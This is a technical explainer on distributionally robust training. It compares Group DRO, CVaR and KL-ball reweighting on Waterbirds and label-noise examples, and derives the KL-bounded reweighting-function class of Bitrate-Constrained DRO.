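# Limiting an adversary's reweighting by KL divergence from a prior in distributionally robust training

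## Training against an adversary that reweights the data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a machine-learning model to perform well on a family of data distributions, not only the one that produced its training set. Training is a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner is the model, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The adversary is a set of weights on the training examples, which training shifts toward the examples where the learner currently does badly. An unconstrained adversary often puts heavy weight on mislabeled examples, which the learner should not fit. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (Setlur et al., 2023) proposes fixing a probability distribution over possible reweightings in advance and limiting how far the adversary's choice can diverge from it, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,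 so that the adversary can target only groups with a short description.

### Waterbirds and the failure of ordinary training

A standard test for such methods is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built with a deliberate flaw. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the resulting counts for the 4,795 training images:

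| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, the type of bird is independent of the background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), each background appears with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds.

Consider a rule that ignores the bird and reads the answer off the background. It classifies 4,555 of the training images correctly, which is 95%, and it gets every image in the two small groups wrong. Ordinary training gives the learner little reason to do better on those groups. Its name in the literature is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss ℓ over the n training examples, each an input x with a label y:

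min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average, so errors on them are cheap.

The small effect of these errors on the average loss does not fully explain the failure, though, because the bird itself predicts the label even better than the background does. Part of the reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple features first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a network learns the misleading feature faster than the relevant one early in training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study what happens to the exceptions later, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A large network can use the background for the majority and memorise the few images that do not fit, which reaches zero training error with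 less memorising than other solutions would need. In their simulations, making the model larger hurt the small groups only when the majority was large enough and the misleading feature informative enough. When they replaced that feature with noise, the harm went away.

A network trained by ERM on Waterbirds does learn what a bird looks like, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ERM networks on several versions of the dataset. The network from the usual version, in which 95% of birds appear on their typical background, scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when tested on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. On ordinary test images, a network trained with the two backgrounds in balance reached 91.9%, and one trained with every bird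 on its typical background reached 38.4%.

Average accuracy hides all this. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a 40% error rate on a group with a 1.2% share lowers the average by less than half a point. The size of the gap depends a good deal on tuning. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reached 85.5% on the worst group with ERM by searching carefully over its settings, while Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report 74.9%. An improvement over ERM therefore means little without knowing how well the ERM baseline was tuned.

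Large pretrained models do not solve the problem either. Roder and Schweighofer also tested three of them without training them on the dataset. The image-text model CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, the segmentation model SAM 3 scored 38.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, instructed to ignore the background, scored 70.6%. CLIP and SAM 3 also scored poorly overall (60.0% and 64.1%), so the background may not account for all of their errors.

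### Group shift and worst-group accuracy

The training and test sets of Waterbirds differ by a group shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the data within each group do not. A collection with many more photographs of ducks in forests would also differ from the training set by a group shift, as long as those ducks looked like the ones in the training set. A blurry camera or an unfamiliar species would not cause a group shift, because either would change how the images within a group look.

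Worst-group accuracy is a model's test accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under group shift, because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on the separate groups. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 85% is right at least 85% of the time whatever the new group proportions are, apart from sampling error in the estimate.

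Two other datasets recur in this literature. In CelebA, the model classifies photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the misleading feature is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender, race or religion.

### The game between learner and adversary

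A reweighting function w gives each example a nonnegative weight w(x, y), with an average of 1 over the training data. An example with weight 2 counts twice, and one with weight 0 drops out. Multiplying the training distribution by w yields a new distribution, so the choice of w determines the data on which the learner has to do well. For a group shift, w is constant within each group and equals the group's new share of the data divided by its old share. For example, giving each of the four Waterbirds groups a quarter of the total requires weights of 0.34 for landbirds on land, 1.1 for waterbirds on water, 6.5 for landbirds on water and 21.4 for waterbirds on land.

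With 𝒲 for the set of reweighting functions open to the adversary, the game is

min over θ, max over w in 𝒲, of (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

In practice, the two players alternate. The adversary moves weight toward data with high current losses, without altering any image or label, and the learner then takes a small step that lowers the reweighted loss.

The learner's objective depends on 𝒲. If 𝒲 contains only the function that gives every example weight 1, the game is ERM. If it contains every reweighting function, the adversary's best move is to put all the weight on the example with the largest loss. The learner then trains for that one image, which quite possibly has a wrong label.

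If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), one could find the right weights once and train on them instead of playing a game. Under mild conditions, some fixed reweighting has the game's solution among its minimisers. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that a solution of the game is still a stationary point of some weighted average loss (a point where the slope is zero), but it need not be a minimum. They construct two loss curves that cross where both bend downward. The larger of the two losses is lowest at the crossing, but their equal-weight average has a local maximum there, so training on that average would move the learner away from the solution.

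Słowik and Bottou conclude more generally that DRO moves the hard part of the problem into the definition of the game rather than removing it. The resulting weights depend on which distributions the designer allowed. This seems right, so the choice of 𝒲 deserves more attention than the algorithm that solves the game.

### Group DRO and its need for labels

If the groups are known, there is a natural choice. Group DRO, the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, lets the adversary change the proportions of the groups and nothing else. With L(θ, g) for the average training loss in group g, the objective is

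min over θ, max over g, of L(θ, g)

This is the same game with 𝒲 restricted to functions that are constant within each group. The adversary picks shares q(g) that add up to 1, and its payoff is Σ q(g) L(θ, g). Because this sum is linear in the shares, the adversary can maximize it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the adversary has three free numbers to set, compared with 4,794 for an unrestricted adversary.

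Training becomes unstable if the adversary jumps from one group to another at every step, so Sagawa and colleagues change the groups' shares gradually. After drawing an example, they multiply its group's share by an exponential of the loss, rescale all the shares to add up to 1, and update the learner in proportion to that group's share.

Group DRO works on Waterbirds if the network is kept from fitting every training image. Under default settings the network fitted them all, including those in the small groups. Reweighting changes almost nothing once all the training losses are close to zero, and worst-group test accuracy was only 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large parameters kept the network from fitting every image, and Group DRO then reached 84.6%, while ERM with the same penalty fell to 21.3%. After a wider search over settings, the figures were 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for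 ERM. This gain in worst-group accuracy came with a drop in average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Reweighting cannot help a group that is missing from the training set, because the group has no examples to upweight. When Roder and Schweighofer deleted the two small groups before training, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%.

A larger practical difficulty is that Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, so the data are triples (x, y, g). Someone has to decide beforehand which attribute matters and then record it for thousands of examples. LaBonte and colleagues note that cost, privacy or fairness concerns can make this difficult. The labels need not be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes, and ran Group DRO over all 64 resulting groups. Accuracy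 on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. But wearing lipstick is closely correlated with the correct attribute, and Group DRO offers no guarantee for a group that nobody has defined.

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, four of which use no group labels in training, and selected the settings of all seven by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method.

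### KL divergence and the unlabelled case

Without group labels, something else has to restrain the adversary, and that calls for a measure of how far its choice strays from a default. KL divergence is the usual one. Let π be a probability distribution over a set of options, fixed beforehand, and let δ be the distribution that the adversary picks. Then

KL(δ‖π) = Σᵢ δ(i) log [δ(i)/π(i)]

The KL divergence is the average under δ of the log ratio between the two probabilities. The natural logarithm gives it in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

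Suppose that π gives four options equal probability and the adversary moves all of it onto one. The other three options contribute nothing to the sum. The remaining one contributes log (1 ÷ ¼) = log 4, which is 1.39 nats or exactly 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one of four options. The divergence is zero if the adversary keeps π and infinite if it puts any weight on an option to which π gives zero probability. Swapping δ and π would make the divergence in this example infinite.

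The options in the formula can be the training examples or whole reweighting functions. If they are the examples, a bound on the divergence limits how far the weights on the data can move from the prior. Setlur and colleagues use reweighting functions.

The difference matters because an adversary that uses only losses cannot distinguish a rare group from scattered bad labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, but they report results on the uncorrected version because that is standard in the literature. If just one label in fifty were wrong, the training set would contain about 96 mislabelled images, which would outnumber its 56 waterbirds on land. Both kinds of image can have a high loss, and limits based only on loss, such as CVaR (the average loss over a worst fraction of the examples), treat them alike. Unlike randomly mislabelled images, however,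 the waterbirds on land share a visible property. This raises the question of which reweightings the adversary should be allowed when the groups are unlabelled.

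## How CVaR and KL balls limit the amount of reweighting

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of loss from finance, caps every example's weight at 1/α, where an ordinary weight is 1 and α is a fraction the designer chooses. At α = 0.1, no example can count more than ten times as much as usual. A KL ball instead limits how far the weights as a whole can move from equal weights. Neither limit needs group labels, and both let the adversary choose which examples gain weight.

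### CVaR as a ceiling on each weight

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, state the ceiling as a share of the total: no example may hold more than 1/(αn) of it. For weights that average 1, this gives

CVaR_α(θ) = max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ, with 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/α and (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

where ℓᵢ is the current loss on example i. The adversary's best strategy is to start with the largest loss and work downward, giving each example the full 1/α until no weight remains. That happens after αn examples, and the rest get nothing. CVaR is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training set. Setting α = 1 gives ERM, and α = 1/n gives training on the single worst example.

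There is an equivalent form with a threshold. Write wᵢ = vᵢ/α, so that every vᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and their average is α. Since the weights average 1, subtracting a number η from every loss and adding it back at the end changes nothing:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ = η + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ vᵢ (ℓᵢ − η)

Now suppose the adversary may ignore the condition on the average of the vᵢ. Its payoff can only rise, and it can decide about each example separately, with vᵢ = 1 if the loss exceeds η and vᵢ = 0 if it falls short. The right-hand side is then an upper bound on CVaR for every η. The bound is exact when η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, because the separate decisions then pick out the right examples. Hence

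CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of [ η + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − η) ]

In this form, the adversary makes a yes-or-no decision on each example, and a single number η controls the total. CVaR training also scales to large datasets. For convex losses, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms whose number of gradient evaluations does not grow with training set size. On the image datasets MNIST and ImageNet, these algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process all the data at every step.

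*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* nevertheless calls this kind of adversary unconstrained. A lower ceiling reduces how much weight can move between sets of examples, but it does not restrict which sets. Since CVaR's weights depend only on the losses, two images that swapped losses would also swap weights.

### An example with 1,000 points

Suppose a training set has 1,000 points. The learner has a loss of 0.1 on each of 850 points, 1.5 on each of 50 points from a real minority, and 2.5 on each of the remaining 100, which have wrong labels. The average loss is 0.41.

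At α = 0.1 the adversary selects 100 points, all of them mislabelled. CVaR is 2.5, and the learner can lower it only by fitting the wrong labels. The minority gets no weight, whereas ERM would give it 5%. At α = 0.15 the adversary selects 150 points, which include the minority. Each selected point has a weight of 6.7, and the mislabelled points hold two thirds of the total. The minority holds the other third, which is the largest share CVaR can give it, because a larger α adds majority points and a smaller α leaves out minority points.

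Without the 100 wrong labels, CVaR would work well here. At α = 0.1, the worst 90 of the remaining 900 points would be the whole minority and 40 majority points, so the minority would get 56% of the weight. The wrong labels prevent this by raising the threshold η from 0.1 to at least 1.5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), a theoretical study of CVaR on heavy-tailed and contaminated data, attributes both CVaR's statistical difficulty and its instability to this threshold, which the data determine.

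The example holds the losses fixed, but they change during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that added 10% or 20% random label noise to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and trained an ensemble that gave extra weight to the images with the highest losses. The ensemble still outperformed baselines without reweighting and a variant that upweighted images at random. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled images are erratic, so they do not stay among the highest from one pass through the data to the next, whereas those of underrepresented images do. This is plausible early in training. The experiment shows that upweighting by loss can work despite label noise. But it compared methods on clean test sets from outside the training distribution and did not track how much weight a known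 minority lost to mislabelled images, so it leaves open how a small group fares when it competes with noise for weight.

### The KL ball and entropic value at risk

A KL ball applies the divergence from the previous section to the training examples. Let P be the training distribution, which gives each example a probability of 1/n, and let Q be the reweighted distribution, which gives it wᵢ/n. Then

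KL(Q‖P) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ

and the KL ball of radius ρ contains every Q for which this is at most ρ. The largest average loss within the ball is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), and its usual parameter is again a fraction α, with ρ = log(1/α). *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives it in two equivalent forms:

EVaR_α(θ) = max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α) of E_Q[ℓ]

EVaR_α(θ) = min over t > 0 of (1/t) [ log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(t ℓᵢ) ) + log(1/α) ]

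The only unknown in the lower formula is t, however large the dataset. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026) has the same expression with λ in place of 1/t. The worst distribution in the ball weights each example in proportion to exp(tℓᵢ), so a larger t shifts more weight to the examples with the highest losses.

The lower formula follows from a bound on tail probabilities. By the Chernoff inequality, the fraction of examples with a loss of at least a is at most exp(−ta) times the average of exp(tℓᵢ), for any positive t. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for a gives the expression inside the minimum. EVaR is thus the lowest loss level for which the inequality guarantees that at most a fraction α of the examples reach it. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) describes EVaR as the tightest upper bound on CVaR that can be obtained from the Chernoff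 inequality.

Under either limit, the adversary cannot give weight to anything to which P assigns zero probability. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* calls this a blind spot of EVaR.

### Why the CVaR set lies inside a KL ball

The KL divergence is the average of log wᵢ under Q, so if no weight exceeds 1/α, the divergence is at most log(1/α). Every reweighting that CVaR permits at level α therefore lies in the KL ball of radius log(1/α). An adversary that can choose any reweighting in the ball can do at least as much harm, so CVaR_α ≤ EVaR_α. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) states the same ordering, with the signs reversed because it deals with rewards.

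Zhai and colleagues also connect KL balls and CVaR through the Rényi divergences. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and CVaR is the limit as the order goes to infinity with the radius held at log(1/α). A KL ball bounds the average log weight, while CVaR bounds the largest log weight.

The difference matters most for single examples. With 1,000 points and α = 0.1, CVaR limits each point to 1% of the total weight. In the KL ball of radius log 10, the adversary can give one point 40% and spread the rest evenly, which uses 2.1 of the permitted 2.3 nats of divergence. A designer can rule this out by imposing both limits, as *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) does.

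The nesting also gives the divergence needed to single out a set of points. If Q spreads all its probability evenly over 100 of the 1,000 points, each has a weight of 10 and the divergence is log 10, about 2.3 nats or 3.3 bits. The divergence depends only on the size of the set, so it is the same for all of the more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 points out of 1,000, whether the points are 100 photographs of ducks in forests or 100 unrelated labelling errors. Smaller sets require more divergence. Singling out the 50 minority points takes log 20, or 3.0 nats, so a KL limit that lets Q single out the minority always lets it single out the larger set of wrong labels too.

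The next table shows how both adversaries would divide the weight in the example. The remainder goes to the majority.

| α | KL radius log(1/α), nats | CVaR: mislabelled | CVaR: minority | KL ball: mislabelled | KL ball: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1.90 | 67% | 33% | 91% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 50% | 25% | 84% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 20% | 10% | 55% | 9% |

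The KL ball serves the minority worse than CVaR in this example because it gives them at most about 9.5% of the weight at any radius, compared with a maximum of 33% under CVaR. The KL ball's exponential weights are larger for a loss of 2.5 than for a loss of 1.5, while CVaR treats all losses above the threshold alike.

### KL balls within patient subgroups

If some group labels are available, a KL ball can operate inside each group. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, do this for medical images. Their starting point is that a good average for a subgroup of patients can hide bad predictions for some of its members. The variant they call DuetMoE+ is for images that come with a subgroup label, such as tumour stage, but without clinical records. It minimises

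Σ over groups g of [ max over Q_g with KL(Q_g‖P_g) ≤ ρ_g of the average patient loss under Q_g ]

where P_g gives equal weight to all training patients in group g. Weight can move from one patient to another in the same group, but it cannot leave the group.

Tian and colleagues prove that, for a small radius, each term is approximately the group's mean loss plus √(2ρ_g) times the standard deviation of its patients' losses. Training with a small radius therefore penalizes variation in the losses, whatever its cause. If the 1,000-point example were treated as one group, the mislabelled points would account for 76% of the variance and the minority for 10%.

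The natural baseline is dMoE, an earlier network with the same architecture but without the robust loss. Both networks outlined the target area for prostate radiotherapy on CT scans of 275 test patients, and were scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with a clinician's outline from 0 to 1. With the robust loss, the 25th percentile of the score rose from 0.625 to 0.740 among patients with stage T1 tumours and from 0.437 to 0.488 among those with stage T2. The T1 group had only 11 patients, so its gain is very uncertain. Mean scores fell slightly at stages T3 (0.693 to 0.688) and T4 (0.778 to 0.758). For outlining the optic cup on retinal images, the mean score of the worst-scoring tenth of each racial group rose by 6.5 points for Asian patients, 8.4 for Black patients and 1.4 for White patients.

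These results suggest that a KL ball can help the patients with the worst predictions if the reference outlines are good enough. Subgroup labels do not remove the KL ball's weakness, because a patient with a careless outline and one with unusual anatomy may have equally high losses. Tian and colleagues raise a related concern that adding clinical records to the robust loss might put too much emphasis on noisy or persistently difficult cases.

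### When the robust classifier is the ERM classifier

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) identified a problem that would remain even if the labels were perfectly clean. Their results cover the f-divergences, which have the form (1/n) Σᵢ f(wᵢ), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = w log w gives KL, and setting f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence.

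The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the adversary increases the expected loss by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers have the same loss, and since f is convex, spreading the weight evenly over them uses the least divergence. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate, and it rises with that rate until it reaches 1. Hu and colleagues prove that as long as the worst-case error is below 1, it ranks any two classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate does, so the most robust classifier is the one that is most accurate on the training distribution.

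For CVaR, Zhai and colleagues give the relationship as a formula:

CVaR_α of the 0–1 loss = min(1, error rate / α)

A Waterbirds classifier that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else has a worst-group accuracy of zero. One that makes 57 errors, spread across the four groups in proportion to their sizes, has about 99% accuracy in every group. At α = 0.1, the first has a CVaR of 0.117 and the second 0.119, so minimizing CVaR favors the first. Minimizing the worst-case error over a KL ball also favors the first if the radius is small enough to keep that error below 1.

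If the worst-case error reaches 1, the ERM solution remains optimal, but worse classifiers may tie with it. The result applies only to deterministic classifiers, so Zhai and colleagues get around it by training several models and drawing one at random for each prediction. Suppose that five models are each right on 90% of the examples, and that at least four of them are right on any given example. The expected error on any one example is then at most 0.2, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model of the same accuracy. Random choice evens out the errors, but the adversary can still single out mislabelled points.

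The most important limit is that learners minimise a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, because the 0–1 loss has no useful slope. For such substitutes, Hu and colleagues prove that robust training with a differentiable f can still yield the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, provided the learner can represent any function and has access to the true distribution. For realistic models, they prove the weaker result that, with a finite dataset and a single real-valued output, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one whose slope grows faster as errors get larger.

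The theorem holds because the adversary's weight on an example never decreases as its loss increases, so multiplying the slope of the original loss by that weight gives the slope of a steeper loss. Robust training can still differ from ordinary ERM. A linear model or a heavily regularised network may settle on a different decision boundary under the steeper loss, and that boundary may happen to be better for a minority. But the theorem shows that this improvement is not guaranteed, and steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers.

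Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers and a KL ball of radius 0.5. They measured the highest error rate that a change in class proportions could cause within the same radius. Compared with ERM, robust training clearly lowered this error on two of eight datasets, from 62.3% to 53.5% on one and from 36.6% to 34.7% on the other. It tied with ERM on one dataset and did worse on five. For changes in the proportions of subcategories within classes, it did worse on all four datasets tested.

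Their remedy is to give all points in a category the same weight and apply the divergence bound to the proportions of the categories. The theorems then no longer hold, because the adversary cannot upweight exactly the misclassified points. On a dataset of printed letters, this lowered the worst-case error under subcategory changes from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary error rate from 17.5% to 34.2%. Someone also has to supply the categories, and CVaR and KL balls were supposed to avoid the need for such labels.

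### Discounting outliers before reweighting

Another approach is to keep the adversary but try to remove the bad points first. Zhai, Dan and two co-authors proposed an early version, DORO, in 2021. At each step, DORO with CVaR discards the fraction ε of points with the highest losses and lets the adversary reweight the rest. In the 1,000-point example, ε = 0.1 removes exactly the mislabelled points, and CVaR at α = 0.1 then gives the minority 56% of the weight. Setting ε = 0.15 removes the minority as well.

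Even with the right ε, the method relies on the wrong labels having higher losses than the minority. Suppose the losses were swapped, with 2.5 for the minority and 1.5 for the wrong labels. Trimming 10% would then discard the whole minority and half of the wrong labels, and the adversary would put most of its weight on the remaining wrong labels. A small group that contradicts a pattern the learner relies on could easily have the highest losses in the dataset.

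*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The usual loss there compares each patient with all others still at risk, so it does not split into per-patient losses that can be sorted and trimmed. The method instead uses two sets of weights. One moves weight away from likely outliers to lower the loss, and the other concentrates weight on the hardest part of the remaining data. For losses that do split, the method reduces to DORO with CVaR.

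In a simulation with 2% outliers, their method fluctuated widely during training without the trimming step. With 5% trimming it was stable, and its concordance index for the worst group was close to 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for a standard model. (The index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance.) They also added outliers to two medical datasets by changing the survival times of the patients with the highest predicted risk. With linear models on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the worst-group index was 0.613, against 0.574 for a χ² ball without trimming and 0.501 for a standard model. On the FLC dataset the indices were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, with standard deviations of almost 0.04 over ten runs, so the methods hardly differ. The artificial outliers contradict the model's predictions by design, so trimming by loss has a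 good chance of finding them, but labelling errors in real data may be less obvious.

Some theory supports trimming. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) studies a version of CVaR that averages only the losses between two quantiles. It cites an earlier finding that small changes in the distribution cause only small changes in such a measure's estimates if and only if the measure trims both tails. Ordinary CVaR lacks this robustness because it keeps the upper tail.

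A KL ball can also limit reweighting that reduces the loss. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, choose weights within the ball to minimise the loss, and they point out that maximising it would increase the influence of wrong labels. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, removing all the weight from those examples requires a KL radius of log(1/(1 − r)). At 10% noise this is 0.105 nats, compared with 2.3 nats to put all the weight on the same examples, because dropping a few examples barely changes the weights of the others. Under suitable assumptions, including a model family that can represent the true labels exactly, the solution recovers all the true labels.

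This method protects against noise but not against group shift, and it lowers the minority's weight before the learner has fitted that group. With the fixed losses of the 1,000-point example, a radius of 0.105 would reduce the mislabelled points' share of the total weight from 10% to 0.7%, and the minority's share from 5% to 1.1%.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that f-divergence sets and CVaR can amplify outliers, so adding outlier protection to them may be counterproductive. They treat corruption of the training data and the later shift to the test data as separate events. An adversary first inspects the clean training data and replaces a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points, and the learner must then do well on shifts of the clean distribution. They measure these shifts by Wasserstein-1 distance,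 which allows points to move but limits the average distance they move, whereas a KL ball only allows points to be reweighted.

For linear predictors with convex losses of bounded slope, this problem becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the parameters. Their algorithm solves it with averages that resist corruption, and they prove that its error is at most proportional to √ε if the clean inputs have bounded covariance. Cutting the corruption from 4% to 1% would halve this bound. Unlike trimming by loss alone, the algorithm looks for outliers in the inputs as well as in the losses. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and it concerns small movements of the data more than changes in group proportions.

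## A KL bound on the choice of reweighting function

In a KL ball, singling out 100 of 1,000 points takes 3.3 bits, whichever points they are. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* applies the KL divergence to reweighting functions instead, so the number of bits needed to single out a set of examples depends on whether some function with a reasonable prior probability selects that set.

### The constrained class

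Let 𝒲 be a set of reweighting functions and π a prior over it. The adversary picks a probability distribution δ over 𝒲, and its information budget γ limits the divergence of δ from π. Each example's weight is the average of w(x, y) under δ. The adversary can therefore reach the class

𝒲(γ) = { E_δ[w] : KL(δ‖π) ≤ γ }

and the learner solves

min over θ, max over w in 𝒲(γ), of R(θ, w)

where R is the reweighted loss from the first section.

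R is linear in w, so averaging it over δ gives the same result as using the averaged weights, and training does not have to draw functions at random. For example, if δ puts 70% probability on a function that gives an image weight 2 and 30% on one that gives it weight 0, the image's averaged weight is 1.4.

The class is also convex, because KL(δ‖π) is convex in δ. If the bound allows the adversary to move all the weight to one group or all of it to another, it also allows every mixture of the two.

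The definition requires a prior that does not depend on the data. Otherwise, a designer could look at the losses and put all the prior probability on the most harmful reweighting, which the adversary could then use with a KL budget of zero.

### Exponential weights and the dual

Hold the learner fixed and write R(w) for the reweighted loss. It is easiest to start with a penalty instead of a hard limit, so that the adversary pays λ for each nat of divergence:

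max over δ of E_δ[R(w)] − λ KL(δ‖π)

The solution multiplies each function's prior probability by an exponential of its reweighted loss:

δ*(w) = π(w) exp(R(w)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_π[exp(R(w)/λ)]

To see why, take logarithms and solve for R(w), which gives R(w) = λ log[δ*(w)/π(w)] + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ KL(δ‖δ*)

The first term does not depend on δ. The second is never positive and is zero only when δ = δ*. So δ* is optimal, and the adversary's best penalised payoff is λ log Z, or λ log E_π[exp(R(w)/λ)]. This identity is the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, which *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Variational Tempered Posteriors for Markov Models* (2021) states for general distributions. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) uses the formula with the sign reversed to derive the distribution over predictors that minimises an average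 loss plus a KL term.

The hard limit follows from the penalty. For any δ within the budget and any positive λ, the payoff E_δ[R(w)] is at most λ KL(δ‖π) + λ log Z, which is at most λγ + λ log Z. Lowering λ moves δ* further from the prior. At the value of λ where KL(δ*‖π) equals γ, both inequalities become equalities, and therefore

max over δ with KL(δ‖π) ≤ γ of E_δ[R(w)] = min over λ > 0 of [ λγ + λ log E_π exp(R(w)/λ) ]

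The formula for EVaR in the previous section has the same form, with t = 1/λ and log(1/α) = γ, but it averages over the losses of single examples rather than the reweighted losses of functions.

At γ = 0 the adversary must keep the prior π, so the learner trains on the average weighting E_π[w]. This is ERM only if the average weighting gives every example a weight of 1. For small positive γ, the worst reweighted loss exceeds the prior's average by about √(2γ) times the standard deviation of the reweighted loss R(w) under π. A small γ therefore has little effect unless R(w) differs between reweighting functions.

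As γ grows, δ concentrates on the function with the largest reweighted loss. If that function has prior probability π(w), putting all of δ's mass on it takes a KL divergence of log(1/π(w)) nats, and a larger budget has no further effect. No budget lets the adversary use a function outside the prior's support. Under a continuous prior, each function has probability zero, so the adversary can only concentrate on smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the worst one, which requires an increasingly large KL divergence.

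### From single points to known groups

The discussion so far applies to any reweighting functions. The menu is the set of functions in the prior's support. With the same formula and budget, different menus can give quite different methods.

Suppose the menu has one function for each training example, which gives that example weight n and all others weight 0. With a uniform prior, the average weight of example i is nδ(i), its reweighted loss is ℓᵢ, and KL(δ‖π) equals the divergence between the reweighted data and the training data, so bounding it gives the KL ball. In the penalised form, the learner minimises λ log((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)). The exponential can grow very large when λ is small. To make this easier to train, *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) replaces the exponential with a function that becomes linear for high losses. Differentiating this function shows that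 it also caps every example's weight at 1/ρ, where ρ is a setting of the method. The setting with the best trade-off in one experiment, ρ = 0.001, gives a cap of 1,000.

Now let the menu have one function per known group, which gives every member of group g the weight 1/P(g), where P(g) is the group's share of the training data, and gives everyone else weight 0. The reweighted loss is then the group's average loss L(θ, g). The adversary's distribution is a set of group shares q, and the game becomes Group DRO with a KL penalty:

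min over θ, max over q, of Σ q(g) L(θ, g) − λ KL(q‖π)

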